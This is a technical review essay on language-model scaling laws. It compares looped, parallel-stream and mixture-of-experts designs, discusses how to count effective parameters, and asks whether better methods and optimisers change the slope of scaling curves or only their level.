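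The model has 3.5 billion parameters, of which 1.5 billion are in the repeated block. The number of passes through that block varied at random during training, averaging about 32, so that users could choose the number later. Training on 800 billion tokens took roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as a dense model with 32 billion parameters would have needed. At 32 passes, the trained model uses as much compute per token as a dense model with 50 billion parameters. The training equivalent is lower because the team backpropagated through only the last eight passes.

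The looped model performed roughly as well as OLMo-7B, which has twice the parameters and took about 10^23 FLOP to train on 2.5 trillion tokens. It scored higher on three of eight standard tests and lower on five. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, it scored 34.8% to OLMo-7B's 6.1%, but its training text was heavily weighted towards mathematics and code. A later version of OLMo-7B trained on better data scored 28.9%, so data probably accounts for much of that gap.

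Geiping and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical model that passed through the block only once. After 180 billion tokens, the looped model scored 9.0% on GSM8K and the single-pass model 1.8%. This shows that looping helps when parameters and data are equal. But the single-pass model used only about a ninth of the compute, so the experiment can't show whether looping was a good use of the extra compute.

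*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced the Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. They repeat the whole stack of layers, eight times for the first 3 trillion tokens and four times after that. If every parameter takes part in every pass, the smaller model took about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, almost the same as Qwen3-1.7B, which trained on nearly five times as much text.

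*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) compares the looped model Ouro-2.6B with the larger Qwen3-4B after further training on reasoning. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, Ouro solved 8 of 30 problems (26.7%) and Qwen3-4B solved 1 (3.3%). Ouro used 2.63 times as much compute per token. It was also trained with a method designed for looped models, while Qwen3-4B was trained with a standard one, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to looping alone.

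*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) also points out that each pass has to wait for the previous one, so the delay before each token grows with the number of passes. The *KV cache*, which holds the intermediate results that attention needs from earlier tokens, normally grows too, because each pass adds its own entries. This growth may be avoidable. When Geiping and colleagues kept the entries of only four passes and overwrote the rest, their model did no worse on a test of conversation.

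### What is one more pass worth?

Neither project compared a looped model with a dense one at equal compute. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, did so with 116 models that all execute 20 layers per token. In the dense models, the 20 layers are all different. In the looped ones, four layers run once, and a block of eight, four or two layers runs two, four or eight times. The team fitted

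L = E + A/(N_once + r^φ × N_loop)^α + B/D^β

where N_loop is the number of parameters inside the loop, N_once the number outside it, and r the number of passes. If φ were 1, running one block r times would be as good as having r different blocks. If φ were 0, the repeats would add nothing.

The fit gave φ = 0.46, so a block run four times is worth 4^0.46 = 1.9 different blocks but takes as much compute as four. For example, a looped model with 410 million parameters performed like a dense model with 580 million but took as much compute to train as one with a billion.

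At equal training compute, the best looped models with four passes had a loss 0.05 to 0.08 nats higher than the best dense models. The gap was still 0.061 nats in a pair of runs with about 20 times the compute of the largest run in the main experiment. That gap is more than twice the difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla under the re-fitted Chinchilla law.

The exponent φ also depends on the training method. It fell to 0.38 when Schwethelm and colleagues cut the backward pass short, as Geiping's team had done, and rose to 0.65 when they added parallel channels to carry information between passes. With φ = 0.38, Geiping's model would be equivalent to one with 1.5 + 32^0.38 × 1.5 ≈ 7.1 billion parameters, close to the size of OLMo-7B. The match may be a coincidence, since the formula comes from models with at most eight passes, and Geiping's model and OLMo-7B were trained on different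 amounts of text.

A power law also implies that enough passes could replace any number of parameters. At Meta, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, replaced it with a formula that levels off:

N_eff = N + κ₁ × N_loop × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/κ₂))

N_eff is the effective number of parameters, which replaces N in the scaling law. For dense models, κ₁ is about 0.37 and κ₂ about 1.4. With these values, even infinitely many passes would raise N_eff by no more than 37% of the loop's own parameter count, and four passes give most of that increase.

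The team fitted both forms to dense models with up to eight passes, then used them to predict the loss at 16. The typical error was 0.009 for the form with a ceiling and 0.031 for the power law. Schwethelm and colleagues likewise describe their power law as an approximation that holds only before the gains level off.

The two laws still disagree about small numbers of passes. Four passes are equivalent to adding 89% of the loop's parameters under the first law and 32% under the second. Differences in training probably explain part of this, given how much φ changed with the method, so neither number necessarily applies to looping in general.

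*Parcae* (2026) holds the number of parameters fixed and adds compute through extra passes. Its looped models matched the task performance of dense models up to twice their size. As the training budget grows, it is best to increase both the number of passes and the amount of text. Extra passes after training help less and less, and Schwethelm and colleagues report that the benefit levels off near the average number used in training.

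### Parallel streams through shared parameters

Instead of running layers one after another, Chen, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models*, run several copies of the input side by side. Their method, ParScale, works as follows:

1. Make P copies of the input and put a different learned prefix in front of each.
2. Run all the copies through the same network at once.
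3. Combine the P predictions in a weighted average, with weights from a small added network.

Each stream adds only about 0.2% to the parameter count. The model resembles the ensembles that Kim and colleagues used on scarce data, except that its streams share almost all their parameters.

The gain depends on how much the streams' errors differ. If the errors have correlation ρ, a plain average leaves a fraction ρ + (1 − ρ)/P of the loss above the floor. Identical streams (ρ = 1) therefore bring no benefit, while eight streams with independent errors would cut that part of the loss to an eighth. In practice, the gains were much closer to the first case. For models with 0.5 to 4.4 billion parameters and up to eight streams, all trained on 42 billion tokens, the loss followed

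L = E + (A/(N × (k × ln P + 1)))^α

with k = 0.39 for Python code and 0.33 for general text. Eight streams are then worth 1.8 times the parameters on code and 1.7 times on general text. The logarithm has no ceiling, but a constant correlation between streams would impose one, and nobody has tested the formula far beyond eight.

A 1.6-billion-parameter model with eight streams averaged 39.1% on coding tasks, about the same as an ordinary model with 4.4 billion parameters (39.2%). On general tasks, it scored 55.7%, slightly better than an ordinary model with 2.8 billion (55.2%). The coding score is higher than expected from the loss, since the formula equates the model to one with only 2.9 billion parameters on code.

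Training with eight streams takes about eight times as much compute as training with one, or 4.4 times as much as that 2.9-billion-parameter model would need. Extra streams have the advantage when the model runs on a device with few users. To generate a token, the chip must load every parameter from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Extra streams add arithmetic but reuse the parameters already loaded. For a single user, Chen, Hui and colleagues estimate that going to eight streams adds 1/22 as much memory and one-sixth as much delay as getting the same improvement by adding parameters. The advantage in delay shrinks when a server handles many requests together.

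A developer can also add the streams late. The team trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model normally on 1 trillion tokens and used eight streams only for a final 20 billion, which raises total compute by about 16%. The model's average scores were 7.3 points higher on mathematics, 4.3 on code and 2.6 on general tasks than those of a control that used a single stream throughout. The control had the same final data and falling learning rate, so this is much cleaner evidence than Google's for U-PaLM.

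### Adding parameters without computation

A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces the feed-forward part of each layer with many alternative versions, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. One design in *SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, has 192 experts in each layer and uses eight for each token. Adding experts increases the stored parameters but leaves the compute per token almost unchanged.

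A scaling law for such models needs a measure of *sparsity*, S, the share of the model that stays idle for each token. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) uses a form that Abnar and colleagues proposed in 2025:

L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/((1 − S)^δ × N^γ)

Here N counts all stored parameters. The first three terms are the Chinchilla law, the fourth makes the loss depend on sparsity, and the fifth lets the effect of sparsity change with model size. The new runs, with S between 0.5 and 0.98, reproduced the earlier pattern. At every compute budget, greater sparsity lowered the best achievable loss, and the best model had more total parameters but fewer active ones.

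*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports the same result for compute budgets of 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. With the number of active experts fixed, the loss kept falling as the total number of experts rose from 2 to 256. The saving in compute also grew with the budget, which is relevant to whether architectures differ in their scaling exponents.

These results hold compute fixed and ignore memory use, so they don't mean that a model should activate as few parameters as possible. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) holds the total number of parameters fixed instead, and finds that loss is lowest when a 30-billion-parameter model activates 40% of its parameters, or a 671-billion-parameter model activates 22%. Approaching those levels reduces loss only slightly for the extra compute required, so the practical optimum is lower. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example,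 activates about a tenth of its parameters.

Comparisons based only on active parameters make sparse models look smaller than they are. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi found that sparse models with 0.3 billion active parameters outperformed a dense model with 1 billion at the same training compute, which they described as a threefold gain in active-parameter efficiency. But the smallest of these sparse models has 1.3 billion parameters in total, more than the dense one. It also trained on about three times as many tokens, because each token took less compute.

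### Looping with experts

A looped model saves parameters and a mixture-of-experts model saves compute, so combining them could offset the weakness of each. Repeated passes can also do more in a sparse model, because the router may choose different experts each time. In one of Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi's models, tokens reached 1.7 times as many different experts in eight passes as in one. In their law, both κ₁ and κ₂ grow as the share of active parameters shrinks. With an eighth of the parameters active, the ceiling on the gain from looping rises from 37% to about 73% of the loop's active parameters.

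Whether this combination helps at equal compute depends on the available memory. For a training budget of 5 × 10^21 FLOP and 3 GB for parameters at 4 bits each, the Meta law predicts that a model with two passes and eight times as many experts as each token uses works best. With 10 GB, it predicts that a model with more parameters, more experts and no looping works best.

*SMELT* reports a better result for looping. It matches compute per token, total parameters and KV cache between looped and ordinary models, usually to within 4%. In one pair, the ordinary model has 12 layers, and the looped one runs the middle six twice. To offset the compute of the six extra layer executions, the researchers made the layers narrower, then raised the number of experts from 192 to 288 to restore the lost parameters.

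The looped models reached a lower loss at all four sizes, the largest with 54 billion parameters. At 10^21 FLOP, the fitted curves imply that looping reduces the training compute needed for the same loss by 15% to 18%, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.2. Looping the middle half of the layers worked better than looping all of them, and two passes worked better than three or four. The Meta models looped all but four layers and did not reshape the network to offset the compute added by the extra passes, which may be why they gained less.

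### A worked comparison

The table compares several versions of one network. The first three rows use figures from Schwethelm and colleagues for a model with 20 layers. The last row is a calculation for the same network with eight experts in each layer and one active per token. Attention accounts for a third of each layer's parameters and the feed-forward part for two thirds, so the total becomes 0.38 + 8 × 0.76 = 6.4 billion parameters.

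| Design | Stored parameters | Memory for parameters | FLOP per token | KV cache per conversation | Conversations on an 80 GB chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 20 layers | 1.14 billion | 2.6 GB | 3.1 billion | 0.7 GB | 105 |
| Looped, equal compute (4 layers run 4 times) | 0.46 billion | 1.2 GB | 3.2 billion | 0.7 GB | 107 |
| Looped, equal parameters (16 layers run 4 times) | 1.15 billion | 2.6 GB | 10.4 billion | 2.4 GB | 31 |
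| Mixture of experts | 6.4 billion | 13.2 GB | 3.1 billion | 0.7 GB | 90 |

The parameter counts leave out embeddings, the memory figures include them at 16 bits per parameter, and each conversation is about 4,000 tokens long.

With φ = 0.46, the looped model in the second row is equivalent to a dense model with about 0.68 billion parameters. It halves the memory for parameters but wastes compute, since the equivalent dense model would need far less per token. The looped model in the third row is equivalent to a dense model with about 2 billion parameters, or only 1.4 billion under the Meta law. It uses 3.3 times as much compute per token as the dense model in the first row, while a dense model with 2 billion parameters would use less than twice as much.

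The mixture-of-experts model needs no extra compute, but it has to keep all its experts in memory. This matters little on a large server chip, where conversations take up most of the memory anyway. On a phone with one user, memory use would rise from about 3 GB to 14 GB. Developers of small devices therefore have a reason to consider looping or parallel streams, even though both use compute inefficiently.

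### What can computation replace?

A common view is that parameters store knowledge and computation does the reasoning. The most direct evidence comes from two models that Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi trained with equal compute, one of them looped and less than half the size of the other:

| Test | 2.9 billion parameters, no looping | 1.3 billion parameters, four passes |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 29.8 | 31.5 |
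| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 46.9 | 42.2 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 13.8 | 9.8 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 39.8 | 27.1 |

The smaller model does about as well as the larger one on reasoning, using 1.5 times the compute per token at inference, but much worse on facts. However, its extra passes left enough compute to train on only about 3 trillion tokens, while the larger model trained on 6 trillion. A model trained on half as much text would probably do worse on facts whatever its size.

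Other results fit this view loosely. ParScale's streams helped slightly more on code than on general text. Schwethelm and colleagues found that dense models were best on factual questions at every budget. They found no consistent difference on mathematics and simple reasoning tasks, but those scores were too noisy to show that the models were equal.

When Geiping and colleagues supplied a relevant fact with each OpenBookQA question, their looped model's score rose from 38.2% to 49.2%, nearly level with OLMo-7B. They conclude that the model had memorised fewer facts but could reason about them. Yet Pythia-12B, an older model without loops, gained more, from 35.4% to 48.0%, so a large gain on this test isn't specific to looping.

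*SMELT* helps separate the effect of looping from the effect of having fewer parameters. Its largest looped model had as many stored parameters as its ordinary counterpart and trained on the same text, and it scored higher in every category, including world knowledge. Looping itself doesn't seem to harm factual knowledge, so the losses elsewhere more likely come from storing fewer parameters or reading less text. More passes, like longer reasoning at inference, can help a model use what it has learned, but they can't recover a fact it never stored.

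### What should count as model size?

In the Chinchilla law, N sets both the training compute per token and the size penalty. It also determines how much memory the parameters need. One number can do all this only in a dense model. For other designs, a scaling law needs three:

- *Executed parameters*, counted once for every use, give the compute per token.
- *Stored parameters* give the memory requirement and probably limit how many facts a model can hold.
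- *Effective parameters* are the size of the dense model that would reach the same loss on the same number of tokens.

In a looped model, the effective number of parameters lies between the stored number and the larger executed number. In a mixture-of-experts model, it probably lies between the executed number and the larger stored number. Researchers can count the stored and executed parameters from the design, but they have to fit the effective number, which changes with the training method and the task. For the looped models of Schwethelm and colleagues, φ was 0.46 for loss, 0.58 for factual questions and 0.71 for reading comprehension, so the same network has a different effective size for each.

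Using the wrong count can cause large errors. Based on stored parameters, Ouro-1.4B's training compute would appear to be 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a fifth of the estimate that includes its repeated passes. The compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the count. For ordinary mixture-of-experts models at 10^21 FLOP, *SMELT* puts it at 56 to 91 tokens per active parameter, well above the 20 for dense models. The same models would need only about 3 to 8 tokens per stored parameter.

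## Do better methods change the slope of the curve or only its level?

Most improvements that researchers have tested at several scales cut the compute needed by about the same factor at each scale. A few seem to cut it by a larger factor as training runs grow. The clearest case is the transformer, whose advantage over the networks it replaced grows with compute, but the most direct evidence for language comes from models with at most 29 million parameters. Nobody has measured a slope for UL2's objective.

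### Why the slope decides an extrapolation

Developers choose methods in small runs and use them in large ones. Suppose the re-fitted Chinchilla law describes an old method, always with the best split between model size and data, and a developer is comparing two replacements. One has a constant compute-equivalent gain of 2. The other has an exponent 10% higher than the old method's (0.196 instead of 0.178). It also has a gain of 2 at 10^19 FLOP, but its gain grows as C^0.1:

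| Training compute | Loss with a constant gain of 2 | Loss with the steeper exponent | Gain of the steeper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | 2.798 | 2.798 | 2.0 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 2.468 | 2.442 | 2.5 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 2.007 | 1.978 | 5.0 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.873 | 1.859 | 10 |

At 10^20 FLOP, the two losses differ by about 1%. Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss of a larger run to within 0.7%, so a developer with a few runs at this scale might well treat the methods as equal. But at 10^26 FLOP, the other method would need five times as much compute to match the loss of the steeper one.

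The divergence is easy to miss on a plot of losses, because the two methods' losses are closer together at 10^26 FLOP, where both are near the floor, than at 10^20. It becomes obvious only after converting the losses into compute.

### Which changes steepen the curve?

Older studies mostly found changes in level. Hestness et al. (2017) and, in machine translation, Bansal et al. (2022) reported that changing the architecture moved the curve but hardly changed its exponent. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay et al., 2022) found that architectures do scale differently, so the best design at one size may not be the best at another. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies compared different sets of architectures. Some later comparisons also found similar slopes for very different methods, such as masked diffusion and causal training.

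Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for changes in slope among the main improvements to language models since 2012. They started with a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most of the gains were small:

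| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising values before each layer's main operation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD, a simpler optimiser | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation | 1.17 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

Together, the changes reduced the compute needed by less than the product of their separate effects. For four changes made since 2017, that product was 3.55, but a transformer with all four reversed needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. Measured from the LSTM, the leading type of language network before the transformer, the product was 21.7 and the actual gain was 7.9. One plausible reason is that the components of a modern network suit one another, so removing any one does more damage than it would in an older design.

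The size of this shortfall depends on how it is measured. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across many model sizes. Using individual training runs, Gundlach and colleagues got 2.7 and 5.9, so by that measure the gains from the four newer changes come much closer to multiplying.

To measure slopes, the team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, whereas a transformer can look back at earlier tokens directly. The team subtracted an assumed floor of 1.9 nats from each loss and fitted a power law in compute to the rest:

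| Network | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |
| Transformer with the four newer changes reversed | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 0.067 |

With these exponents, the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. The measured gain was 7.9 at a loss 3.4 nats above the floor and 29 at a loss 2.5 nats above it.

Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference between the two transformers as negligible and call the newer changes scale-invariant. That is reasonable for a small run. But if the difference in slope, 0.089 versus 0.093, were real and persisted, the gain would nearly double between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP.

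A steeper slope for transformers is plausible, and Droppo and Elibol had already found one in speech modelling in 2021. The size of the difference is much less certain. The LSTMs learned from error signals that reached back only 32 tokens, while the transformers could use 128, which may have limited the larger LSTMs and flattened their curve. The team tuned the learning rate for each type of network but copied most of the LSTM's other settings from a 2017 study, and acknowledges that a thorough search might improve the LSTM's scaling.

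### Chinchilla's split as an efficiency gain

The other scale-dependent improvement in the study is the move from Kaplan's split between model size and data to Chinchilla's. This change needs no new network or optimiser. Under Kaplan's rule, the number of tokens grows only as C^0.27, so the data penalty in the re-fitted Chinchilla law shrinks as C^(−0.099). With the best split, the total penalty shrinks as C^(−0.178), so Kaplan's rule wastes a growing share of the budget as compute increases.

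Gundlach and colleagues calculate this waste by assuming that the Chinchilla law is correct and then applying Kaplan's split to it:

N = 3.6 × 10^−6 × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27

The efficiency gain is C divided by the compute that an optimal split would need for the same loss. The team used the rounded constants from the original Chinchilla paper, which give too much weight to data. The table adds the gain under the re-fitted constants:

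| Training compute | Kaplan's split | Gain, original constants | Gain, re-fitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 50 billion parameters, 43 billion tokens | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 720 billion parameters, 115 billion tokens | 13 | 6 |

Developers didn't follow Kaplan's rule this closely in practice. The last row uses Gopher's compute budget, but Gopher was less than half the size the rule prescribes, and the optimal split would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 2. Following the rule exactly could have wasted more compute than was actually wasted on Gopher, the best-known case.

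### How much have methods improved since 2012?

The question of slope also affects estimates of past progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of published language models and estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, a doubling of efficiency every eight months. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the experiments on small models. Gundlach and colleagues combined their measured gain over the LSTM, a factor of 7.9, with published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better tokenisers, and got a total factor of only about 76.

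Their answer is that the missing gains appear at larger scale. For a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they multiply three factors:

- 352 for replacing LSTMs with transformers that follow Kaplan's split
- 3.7 for changing to Chinchilla's split
- 2.6 for everything else, mostly a published estimate of 2 for mixture-of-experts models

The product is about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add up, the first two factors account for 88% of it.

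That 88% is the full share of two innovations whose gains grow with scale, not just the part that comes from scale. The team estimates a total gain of about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, which is already more than a third of the overall gain in logarithmic terms. The rest depends on extrapolating the curves.

Anson Ho, who led the earlier estimate, points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the calculation extrapolates from them by about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the estimated total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Their conclusion that scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain held in these tests, but the total is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

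The total may also be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts models is too low and should grow with compute. It cites one estimate of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and another of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total from 3,360 to about 12,000, although the two estimates differ too much to support a single figure.

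The figure of 22,000 is no more certain. Ho's statistical model assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. In a 2025 note on selection bias, Parker Whitfill argued that this can distort the result, because a laboratory's compute and the quality of its methods may be correlated. Gundlach and colleagues describe the possible correction as a roughly tenfold reduction in total progress, which would leave a gain of about 2,200. Ho describes it as a growth rate up to nine times slower, which, for exponential growth, could leave a gain of only about 3 over the whole period.

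When slopes differ, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline, and a trend measured against an old baseline can continue without any new invention. If each mixture-of-experts transformer in a series is trained with more compute than the last but is otherwise unchanged, and the gain over dense transformers is a constant factor of 2, then a comparison with dense transformers shows no progress over time. Compared with LSTMs, the same models appear to become about 63% more efficient each year, simply because they are getting larger.

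### Better methods or better data?

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) avoided the long extrapolation by training combinations of old and new methods on old and new text. They chose a representative open model recipe and text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and used up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Because losses on different training texts aren't comparable, they measured performance by the average score on ten fairly easy tests.

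By 2025, better text had improved efficiency by a factor of 12 and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, which is less than the factor of 44 from multiplying the separate gains. Patel and Han report that the effects on test scores were mostly independent, so the shortfall may come from how they converted scores into compute. This mismatch is another reason to be careful about multiplying separately measured gains.

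Better data could therefore account for much of the gap between 3,360 and 22,000, since Gundlach's total leaves data out. But the gain of 12 may not hold in large runs either. Small models benefit from careful filtering because they have little capacity, while Patel and Han suspect that large ones can make use of more mediocre text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until no filtering is best.

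Model recipes may have the opposite problem. Some changes mainly keep very large runs stable, so they bring little or no gain in a small run that was already stable. A multiplier measured at 10^19 FLOP would miss most of their value.

Estimates from released models don't resolve the question of slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates annual gains of 4 to 8 times from two families of Llama models, with some intervals reaching from 1 to 10. There is too little data to test whether gains depend on scale, so the paper assumes they don't. Similar figures from different sources don't necessarily confirm each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues this about three published estimates with halving times between six and eight months, two of which concern training efficiency while the third concerns the efficiency of running a model.

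### Do optimiser gains shrink with scale?

Optimisers are a good test case because a developer can replace one without changing the model or the training text. The main alternative to AdamW is Muon, which updates each matrix of parameters as a unit instead of adjusting each parameter separately.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimiser separately. AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as many tokens as the best alternatives in the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as many at 1.2 billion parameters. Earlier papers had often reported a twofold speedup, but much of that came from a badly tuned AdamW baseline. Changing only the learning rate in a widely used recipe could make AdamW twice as fast.

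Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, also saw Muon's early lead shrink as compute grew, while AdamW variants designed for stability became more useful. But they took their Muon settings from Wen's study, so a mistake in how those settings change with size could affect both results.

Other studies found no decline. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon all had exponents of about 0.05. To reach the same loss, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and 2.01 times as much as the modified version. These fits assume that the loss has no floor, because the runs covered too narrow a range to estimate one. The fits are adequate for comparing optimisers within that range, but they are a weak basis for extrapolation.

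Tuning may explain some of the disagreement. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found a gain of about 1.4 that persisted from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they scaled the settings carefully. But careful tuning can also remove most of a gain. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined a variant of Muon with a different weight-decay rule and found that comparisons with a poorly tuned baseline overstated its benefit roughly tenfold. The small remaining benefit grew with model size, but this trend has only three points, two of which come from single runs at each setting.

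Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, tried to separate how an optimiser affects scaling with model size from how it affects scaling with data. They trained models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 30 to 200 tokens per parameter. When they fitted a separate Chinchilla law to each optimiser, AdamW had larger exponents than Muon for both size (0.49 against 0.40) and data (0.38 against 0.27), but also a higher loss floor (2.11 against 1.90). By these fits, AdamW improves faster but towards a worse limit. However, removing a single run could change the fitted constants substantially, so comparing the exponents this way is almost meaningless.

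The team therefore gave all optimisers the same exponents and floor and fitted only two multipliers for each:

L = E + A/(ρ_N × N)^α + B/(ρ_D × D)^β

ρ_N is the number of AdamW parameters that one parameter is worth, and ρ_D is the same for tokens. Muon had a ρ_N of 0.96 and a ρ_D of 2.08 for OLMo-style models, and 1.02 and 1.41 for Llama-style models. Muon's benefit seems to come almost entirely from learning more per token. This law predicted the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with less than half the squared error of the separate fits.

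Better predictions support using shared exponents in practice, but they can't show that the true exponents are equal, because the law assumes they are. Volkova and colleagues also analyse a simplified mathematical problem in which a faster optimiser does change the exponent. To recover a constant multiplier, they need an extra assumption about how that problem relates to real training.

The strongest evidence for a change in slope comes from another simplified problem. Ramani and Jain trained only the last layer of networks, with all other parameters random and fixed. On data meant to resemble the statistics of language, a stand-in for Muon had a model-size exponent of 0.31, compared with 0.16 for a stand-in for AdamW. Both took 2,000 training steps at every size, so the AdamW stand-in's flatter curve may partly reflect unfinished training. Nobody has shown a comparable difference in language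 models, where Wen's results point the other way.

### Can small experiments reveal the slope?

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show how much tuning a reliable slope requires. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. With 4 random combinations of training settings per scale, no law was visible, and with 16 they still couldn't fit one reliably. The law became clear with 64 combinations and accurate only with 256.

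Small models need this much searching because few settings work well for them. Only 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result for the 4-million-parameter model, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A method tested with mediocre settings is therefore likely to lose more performance in small models than in large ones. That can make its curve look too steep, or make a competing method's advantage seem to shrink with scale.

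This matters for the LSTM comparison, which used models in the same size range and eight learning rates at each size. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, since Lourie's team searched over many settings at once. Even so, the narrow confidence intervals around the LSTM exponent, at most 0.001 either way, measure only how well the line fits the runs, not whether better settings would change the line.

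Small experiments can still be useful for ranking methods. Lourie and colleagues found in small models that normalising before each layer's main operation helps more as models grow, which agrees with what developers learned over years of larger runs. But they warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss itself. It's safer to conclude from such experiments that a method's advantage grows than to calculate how large it will be at 10^26 FLOP.

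### Does U-PaLM change Chinchilla's advice?

In November 2022, soon after the U-PaLM paper appeared, a reader asked online whether its results should change how developers think about dataset size. One answer was that the shape of the scaling law would probably stay the same, but the best model for a given compute budget would have more parameters (perhaps 1.5 times as many) and train on fewer tokens (perhaps two thirds as many).

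This follows if the new objective makes each token worth m ordinary tokens and changes nothing else. The loss is then

L = E + A/N^α + B/(mD)^β

If a better method makes each token worth m tokens, the effective number of tokens is D′ = mD. Since C = 6ND, we have 6ND′ = mC, so the compute-performance frontier moves exactly as if compute had risen m-fold. In the Chinchilla law, the best N grows as C^a, with a = β/(α + β), so the method raises the best N by a factor of m^a. Because actual compute hasn't changed, D must fall by the same factor. When α and β are about equal, a is about one half and the factor is about √m.

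With m = 2.25, the best model has 1.5 times the parameters and is trained on 0.67 times the tokens. Chinchilla's compute budget would then train a model with 105 billion parameters on 0.93 trillion tokens. The best ratio falls from 20 tokens per parameter to about 9, but it is still the same at every budget.

Under the re-fitted law, a developer could get nearly all of the 2.25-fold gain by adopting the new objective, without changing the model's size. Keeping Chinchilla's split would take only about 8% more compute than the new optimal split to reach the same loss.

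The direction of the shift depends entirely on the assumption that the objective improves the value of tokens. If it also makes each parameter worth n ordinary ones, the total gain is m × n and the best model size changes by about √(m/n). The same overall gain can then call for a larger model, a smaller one or no change:

| Effect of the objective | Compute gain | Best model size | Best number of tokens |
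|---|---|---|---|
| Each token is worth 2.25 | 2.25 | × 1.5 | × 0.67 |
| Each parameter is worth 2.25 | 2.25 | × 0.67 | × 1.5 |
| Tokens and parameters are both worth 1.5 | 2.25 | unchanged | unchanged |
| The floor E is lower | grows with compute | unchanged | unchanged |

We can't tell from Google's data which row applies. Its savings rates compare snapshots of PaLM and U-PaLM at the same model size. If each token is worth m, the savings rate should equal m at every snapshot. At 540 billion parameters, the rate stayed close to constant, going from about 2.2 at the first snapshot to 2.35 at the second, or from 1.6 to 1.7 without the small CB test.

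But a lower floor would produce almost the same pattern. If U-PaLM's floor were 0.035 nats below PaLM's, the re-fitted Chinchilla law would predict savings rates of about 2.0 and 2.4 at those snapshots. Two measurements from single training runs can't distinguish this from a constant value. The law makes a gain from parameters alone unlikely, because PaLM 540B trained on so little text for its size that each parameter would have to be worth about 300. A mixture of effects remains possible.

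These calculations also assume that test scores track loss, because Google calculated its savings from scores. In the original UL2 experiments, decoders with nearly equal losses had quite different one-shot scores. If U-PaLM scores higher at the same loss, its results give no reason to change the split that minimises loss.

A proper test would train several model sizes on several amounts of text with each objective, then fit m and n separately. No one has run this test for UL2, but Volkova's experiments did it for optimisers, and there the token-only assumption held up well. With Muon's multipliers, the best model would be about 1.5 times larger than with AdamW for OLMo-style models, and about 1.2 times larger for Llama-style models.

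## What follows for forecasting the capabilities of future models?

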